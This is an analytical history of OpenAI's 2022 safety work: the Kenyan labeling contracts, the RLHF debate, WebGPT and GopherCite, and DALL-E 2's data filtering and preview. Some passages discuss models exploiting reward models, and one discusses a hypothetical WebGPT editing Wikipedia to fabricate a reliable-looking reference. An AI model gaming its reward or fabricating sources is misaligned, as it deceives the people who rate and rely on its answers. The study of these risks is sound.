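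The models' effects on society were even harder to measure. OpenAI had run several internal studies, which often "raised more questions than answers". It had heard of large productivity gains in copywriting and summarizing, and of jobs lost and created, but did not know the net effect. On the same day as the post, it published a research agenda on how Codex might affect the labor market and invited outside researchers to work on it.

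### The labeling contracts in Kenya

A classifier learns from examples that people have labeled, so those people have to read the worst material. In a footnote to the March post, OpenAI called protecting these labelers' mental health "an industry-wide challenge". OpenAI did not mention that a contractor had just withdrawn from this work.

The contractor was Sama, a San Francisco company with workers in Kenya. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for Time, reported that OpenAI had been sending Sama tens of thousands of passages of text since November 2021, some of which described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in detail. One labeler described the work as torture. The labelers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023). According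 to Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*, Time found that the contracts were worth $200,000 in total and that OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the labelers received.

In February 2022, Sama also began a pilot project to supply OpenAI with sexual and violent images, some of them illegal under US law. Sama canceled all its work for OpenAI that month, eight months early. It said that OpenAI had added the illegal categories only after the project began. OpenAI told Perrigo that there had been a miscommunication and that it had never intended to collect images of child sexual abuse. It also said it had not opened the images. OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers had helped build its tool for detecting toxic text, and said such labeling was a necessary step in keeping violent and sexual material out of training data.

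OpenAI and Sama gave conflicting accounts of the images, and it is unclear from the published statements who was at fault. The low pay is better established. OpenAI paid Sama several times what the workers took home. Sama set the wages, but OpenAI chose the contractor and the material.

In June 2022, OpenAI and two other sellers of language models, Cohere and AI21 Labs, issued joint principles for releasing them. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) includes a clause on treating "all labor in the language model supply chain with respect", which gives the example of letting labelers opt out of a task but sets no standard for pay. Other principles closely follow the March post. They call for publishing rules against misuse, enforcing them with measures such as rate limits and application reviews, documenting a model's weaknesses, and disclosing lessons about safety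 and misuse. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft made statements of support, but the principles were voluntary and had no means of enforcement.

Brundage traced the principles to a disinformation workshop in the fall of 2021, where the three companies compared the misuse they were seeing. He said in SuperDataScience's *A.I. Policy at OpenAI* (2022) that the companies had already been reading and borrowing from one another's rules.

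### Whether safety work sells

OpenAI's most optimistic claim in March was that safety work can also make a product more valuable. InstructGPT was its main example. OpenAI wrote that the project had begun as research on long-term alignment problems, without a commercial motive, and that developers then overwhelmingly preferred the result. Developers could also leave worked examples out of their prompts, which freed space for other things. Even a safeguard like rate limits had helped customers control their spending.

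The post names two exceptions. More powerful systems will often take longer to test and align, which delays any profit from them. A product can also benefit its buyers while harming other people. For example, fully automated copywriting can save its users work but fill the internet with poor text. OpenAI said it would invest in safety even where it cost money. That August, Brundage said he hoped commercial usefulness would spread safety measures through the industry, but he thought nobody should count on it and wanted governments involved.

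Some people who worry about advanced AI have a different objection to RLHF. They think that by making products more profitable, it draws money into building more powerful systems before anyone knows how to make them safe. In the post, OpenAI quoted its charter's concern about a competitive race, but it did not consider that its alignment research might speed one up.

Paul Christiano, who had led the OpenAI team working on RLHF until early 2021, answered the objection in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) argued that researchers need to build the simple solution before they can study where it fails, and that more ambitious alignment methods use the same parts. He thought RLHF had so far had little effect on profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that other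 people would have developed RLHF soon anyway, and that holding it back would hide how capable the models already were and so lead to a more sudden jump later.

A critic replied in the comments that ChatGPT differed little from GPT-3 except for RLHF, and that it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and led to roughly $10 billion of added investment in AI. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mostly for other reasons: it was easy for anyone to use, it was built for conversation, and the public had not noticed how much the underlying models had improved since 2020. He expected supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

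Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first appeared. Once the critic explained that the $10 billion was part of some $200–500 billion in total investment, Christiano was probably happy to agree. He guessed that without ChatGPT's release, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks for the added investment. Neither had much basis for these numbers.

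OpenAI's API gives some evidence on the narrower question of whether customers were paying for RLHF. The FeedME models of early 2022 sold well, which favors Christiano's view. Labelers in the InstructGPT paper clearly preferred the RLHF model to the supervised one, but that supervised model, unlike the FeedME models, had not been trained on top-rated answers. One commenter suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only a little and do more to prevent bad ones, which could matter a great deal to a company launching a public chatbot.

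Christiano has the better case about reinforcement learning for the API in early 2022. But his argument is a weaker defense of human feedback as a whole, because imitating top-rated answers also depends on human ratings. OpenAI itself claimed that training models to follow people's intentions made them much easier to sell. If so, the critics' concern applies to this training whichever method OpenAI used.

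## WebGPT after publication and the preparation of DALL-E 2

While customers were moving to the Instruct models, OpenAI had two other systems that outsiders could not use. It had described WebGPT, a research prototype that looks up answers on the web, in December 2021. It was also preparing DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, and announced it on 6 April 2022.

### How WebGPT answers a question

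GPT-3 answers from what it retained in training and tends to make things up when asked about something obscure. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) gave it a text-only web browser. At each step, the model receives a written summary containing the question, the text at its current place on the page and a few other details. It replies with one command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The summary is its only record of earlier steps. When the model quotes a passage, the software saves the extract with the page's title and domain name. After at most 100 actions, the model stops browsing and writes its answer from the question and the saved extracts.

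GPT-3 could not use these commands at first, so contractors demonstrated them by answering about 6,000 questions in a graphical version of the browser. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate the contractors command by command. Labelers then compared about 21,500 pairs of model-written answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train a reward model, much as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

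They tried two ways of using the reward model. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other, best-of-n, needs no further training. The model answers the same question up to 64 times, and the reward model picks the highest-scoring answer. Labelers preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time, but preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers only 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues suggested that 64 attempts let the model visit many more websites and judge afterward which searches had gone well. They also suspected that reinforcement learning was more prone to exploiting the reward model's mistakes. So the best WebGPT, like the Instruct models on the API, relied on human ratings but used no reinforcement learning in its final training.

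### How good the answers were

Labelers preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, counting ties as half. A model that only imitated people would not be expected to pass 50%, so the ratings evidently helped. But OpenAI described the model's and demonstrators' answers as similar in factual accuracy, so WebGPT's small advantage probably came from something else that labelers valued, such as coherence.

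New contractors, given very brief instructions, preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The researchers had removed WebGPT's references for this test. They considered the lower 56% result more meaningful because Reddit answers usually cite nothing that a labeler could check, many ELI5 questions get only a few careless replies, and the difference in style made it easier to tell who had written each answer.

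WebGPT did worse on unfamiliar questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked whether dreaming of doing something and making a wish will bring success, WebGPT found a website that supported the idea and began its answer by affirming that a person can fulfill a wish through "the power of thought".

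The comparison with GPT-3 is a little uneven because people graded WebGPT's answers, while an automatic grader scored GPT-3's. The researchers also cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens, which accidentally left about 3% of them blank, and blank answers counted as truthful.

References were meant to help labelers, because it is much easier to judge whether a quoted passage supports a claim than whether the claim is true. But this rewards a model for finding passages that labelers will find convincing, whether or not they are representative. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. They also worried that citations would make people trust WebGPT's answers too much.

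### GopherCite

In March 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a rival system with the same weakness. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, which is built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite's software sends the user's question to Google unchanged and gives the model long passages from the resulting pages, so the model does not browse. The model writes an answer and adds a quotation, which the software can restrict to words that appear in the source.

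The DeepMind researchers prompted Gopher to produce tens of thousands of answers and had raters pick out the good ones, rather than paying people to demonstrate the task. This approach, which was close to OpenAI's FeedME, left about 5,000 examples for the first round of training. The researchers then trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs and used it both for reinforcement learning and for choosing among many answers.

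Raters checked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to establish it. GopherCite's best versions passed both tests on 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 ELI5 questions. Because the sets were small, the margins of error are 6 or 7 points either way. GopherCite could reply "I don't know" when the reward model's score fell below an adjustable threshold. When it skipped the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, its pass rates on the rest rose above 90% and 80%. WebGPT had no such threshold, although people dodged the question in some of its demonstrations.

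Raters preferred GopherCite's answers to those from Reddit 42.9% of the time. Menick and colleagues warned that this figure was not comparable with WebGPT's, because they had used only Reddit answers that contained links, which tend to be better than average.

GopherCite did not improve truthfulness on TruthfulQA. A quotation can support an answer and still be false, or come from a page about a fictional world. WebGPT did improve on this test, perhaps because its labelers were told to look for trustworthy sources, while the DeepMind team did not try to screen out unreliable ones.

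### Truthfulness as practice for harder problems

In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (Hilton, January 2022), Jacob Hilton, one of WebGPT's four lead researchers, explained why he thought such work mattered for AI safety. He proposed building language models that are as useful as their competitors and rarely state "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the model could feasibly have known better. Repeating a superstition would be negligent if the model's training data included the correction, but getting an obscure date wrong might not be, since the model may not have had the information.

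Hilton argued that this problem resembles the problem of aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), but is small enough to make progress on within a few years. In both cases the system has to compete with less careful ones, rare failures matter, and human approval is an unreliable guide to whether the system is doing the right thing. He wrote that WebGPT already showed signs of human judgment breaking down as a training target.

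He also described what success might look like. People would exchange text messages with an assistant that could do most short text-based tasks. In ordinary use, 99.9% of the claims it made without hedging would be free of negligent falsehood, and 90% of AI researchers would be unable to get it to state one in ten messages back and forth. Apart from the demanding standard of truthfulness, this is a fair description of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November.

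One reader worried that researchers would make models honest on 98% of questions and then treat alignment as 98% solved. The reader thought the remaining questions, which require a model to go beyond anything like its training examples, might contain nearly all of the difficulty. Hilton replied that he would search for tasks that made the model fail and train on those. This didn't persuade the reader, because adding labeled examples of hard cases only widens the range of questions that resemble the training data. WebGPT's results give this objection some support, since the model matched people's accuracy on the kind of question it had trained on but was less accurate than people on TruthfulQA.

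Another reader argued that methods that keep weak models truthful might fail on clever ones, just as what keeps a small child believing in Santa Claus stops working when the child grows up. Hilton largely accepted that his plan suited a world in which AI improves gradually. He also acknowledged that truthful models are worth money and could draw investment into larger ones, a worry critics also had about RLHF. He thought this was a reason to be careful about publishing and deployment, but not a major concern.

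### The dispute over web access

WebGPT had a live connection to the web during and after training. Nakano and colleagues warned in their paper that a model that could fill in forms, for example, might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its answer, and that reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behavior. WebGPT could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links, and the researchers judged the risk very low. They added that developers of more capable models should have to meet a higher burden of proof before connecting them to the web, even for training.

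A LessWrong commenter explained that following a link sends a type of request that is supposed to leave a website unchanged, but that on badly built sites such requests have logged people out, deleted files and banned users. OpenAI acknowledged that links can have side effects, but said that WebGPT did not appear to be anywhere near capable enough to exploit them dangerously.

In the main argument, on LessWrong in August 2022, a critic described WebGPT as roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet" and called this close to the worst direction AI research could take. The critic worried that other researchers would follow OpenAI's example with stronger models, in a setting that rewards independent action and where actions can have permanent effects, but did not think WebGPT itself was dangerous. The description is a bit unfair to the best version of WebGPT, which did not use reinforcement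 learning, but the researchers did train other versions using reinforcement learning with live internet access.

Hilton had already answered a version of this objection in his essay. He thought that a more capable AI system needs less access to do harm, so only very tight restrictions would add much safety, and these would make research expensive. He preferred to discover risks while the stakes were low. But he saw a clear line at training models on tasks that require changing something in the real world, and thought researchers should consider carefully before crossing it.

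The critic thought this sounded like giving up a safety measure because it was inconvenient, and argued that partial restrictions could still help, for example by making it harder for a model to learn how to manipulate people. Someone who had advised the WebGPT team about the risk early in the project defended it, arguing that intelligence was the main source of danger and that a weaker model with web access was therefore preferable to a stronger offline model that did the same work. The adviser added that an AI system that would be dangerous online would very likely cause harm offline too, and that people who trusted its isolation might be careless. If a later WebGPT were caught cheating its reward model, the adviser thought, researchers would learn a lot with little harm done.

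The adviser's argument is the better one about WebGPT, whose actions were few and easy to inspect, but it is less convincing as a general policy. It assumes that developers will accept weaker models in exchange for web access, when they might well want both strong models and web access. The adviser conceded that an exciting demonstration could speed up work in the area and that publishing WebGPT might conceivably have done more harm than good. GopherCite, which read search results without choosing its own searches or links, suggests that researchers could have studied citations with much less of this risk.

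### How DALL-E 2 makes an image

DALL-E 2 relies on CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that turns images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings, and gives an image and its caption similar embeddings. As Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues explain in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), a model called the prior first uses the caption to produce a matching image embedding. A second model, the decoder, starts with random noise and removes it step by step to produce a 64 by 64 pixel image that matches the embedding. Two more models enlarge the image to 256 and then 1,024 pixels a side. The embedding records an image's content and style but leaves out minor details, so DALL-E 2 can make many variations of an image from a single embedding.

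In OpenAI's comparison with the first DALL-E, evaluators preferred DALL-E 2 for realism 88.8% of the time and for matching the caption 71.7% of the time (BigDATAwire, 2022). That realism was also a large part of the risk. In *DALL·E 2 Preview: Risks and Limitations*, which accompanied the launch, OpenAI warned that such models could produce deceptive content and change how much people trust images in general.

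### Filtering the training images

OpenAI trained DALL-E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how OpenAI removed violent and sexual images before training. It first trained classifiers on a few hundred examples for each category. To reduce false alarms, it then had people label images that the classifiers had flagged. People also labeled images similar to ones the classifiers had missed.

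OpenAI set the filters for DALL-E 2's training data to remove too much rather than too little, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of those images did not break OpenAI's content rules. To test the effect, the staff trained one copy of GLIDE, an older OpenAI image generator, on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less material that was explicit or violent when prompted for it.

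The filtered model also produced fewer images of women. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model made more images of men than of women, and the filtered model made almost nothing but men. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualized contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have fallen only to about 48% of their combined total. That shift is too small to explain the results for "a ceo" by itself, so the filters probably affected some kinds of images much more than the average.

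OpenAI corrected for this by making some of the remaining images count more in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image x came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and gave each image the weight:

weight(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

Suppose a collection has 100 photos of cats and 100 of dogs, and a filter leaves 50 cats and 25 dogs. Dogs have gone from half of the collection to a third, so each remaining dog photo gets a weight of 1.5. Cats have gone from half to two thirds, so each cat photo gets a weight of 0.75. A dog photo now counts twice as much as a cat photo, which restores the original balance.

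OpenAI used a simple classifier that recognized only broad categories, because one that learned exactly which images the filter removes would give all the surviving images the same weight and correct nothing. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within 1% of their original values.

This repair is clever but limited, because it only returns the model to the bias of the unfiltered internet data, which already favored male chief executives. OpenAI said it was not trying to fix that bias here. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reproduced OpenAI's own examples of gender and racial bias in DALL-E 2's pictures of lawyers and flight attendants.

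### Removing duplicates

OpenAI also wanted DALL-E 2 to make new images rather than copy its training data, as its predecessors had sometimes done. Such copying raised questions of copyright and privacy. When staff gave an earlier model 50,000 captions from the training data, they found a few hundred copied images. Almost all were simple graphics with many near-duplicates in the data, such as one drawing of a clock set to different hours.

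Comparing every pair of images would have required hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons. The staff instead sorted the images into groups of similar ones and looked for duplicates only within each group. In a trial on part of the data, this found 85% of duplicate pairs. Repeating the sorting five times, with different boundaries between groups, raised the share to 97%.

Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the images. OpenAI feared that this would hurt quality, but evaluators slightly preferred the model trained without duplicates. On the same 50,000 captions, the new model reproduced no training images, even when staff compared each result with the whole training set. This is strong evidence that the fix worked for whole images, though a test of this size cannot exclude a rate of a few copies per 100,000. The test also does not cover images that copy only part of a training image.

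### Red teaming and the limited preview

In February 2022, according to Vox, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for faults in DALL-E 2. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said in an interview carried by KQED that the company had worked with people from universities and civil society groups on disinformation, bias, violence and harmful images involving children. One of the red teamers' main recommendations was to limit the first release to trusted users, and OpenAI did so. About 400 people got access, including employees, board members, and academics and artists the company had chosen. None of them could use it commercially.

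This was more cautious than the release of GPT-3, which outside researchers were still testing for bias while businesses built products on it. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, had told Vox in 2021 that this order "maybe" should change for future models, and with DALL-E 2 it did. But Miles Brundage told Vox that some OpenAI researchers were eager to release the system because others were catching up, and OpenAI warned in its risk document that the preview could lead others to invest more in the technology. Limiting access to 400 people did not reduce that risk, because competitors could learn what was possible from the announcement alone.

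During the preview, filters rejected prompts and uploaded images that seemed to break the content policy, and software and staff monitored for misuse. OpenAI asked users not to share realistic images that included faces. In *Playing with DALL·E 2*, one early user removed a picture for this reason. The user also found that people looked much less convincing than animals, and wondered whether OpenAI had done this on purpose.

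*DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported on 18 May that users had made more than 3 million images. OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly. Reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations and closed the accounts responsible. That is fewer than 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 downloaded or shared images.

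OpenAI's March account of misuse had not included a rate like this one. But this rate covers people OpenAI had mostly picked by hand and leaves out violations that the systems missed, so it was a poor guide to what the public would do. Jang wrote that OpenAI believed the rule on faces had limited harm, but gave no figures for this. The company kept the rule and began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list.

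As more people joined, OpenAI tightened some of its safeguards and began rejecting uploads with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures. It also changed how DALL-E 2 handles prompts such as "firefighter" that mention a person without specifying race or gender. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. Researchers soon noticed that the system seemed to be quietly adding words like "black" and "female" to prompts, according to a New Scientist report collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 179*. If they were right, OpenAI had changed the prompts that reached DALL-E 2 without reducing the bias in the model.
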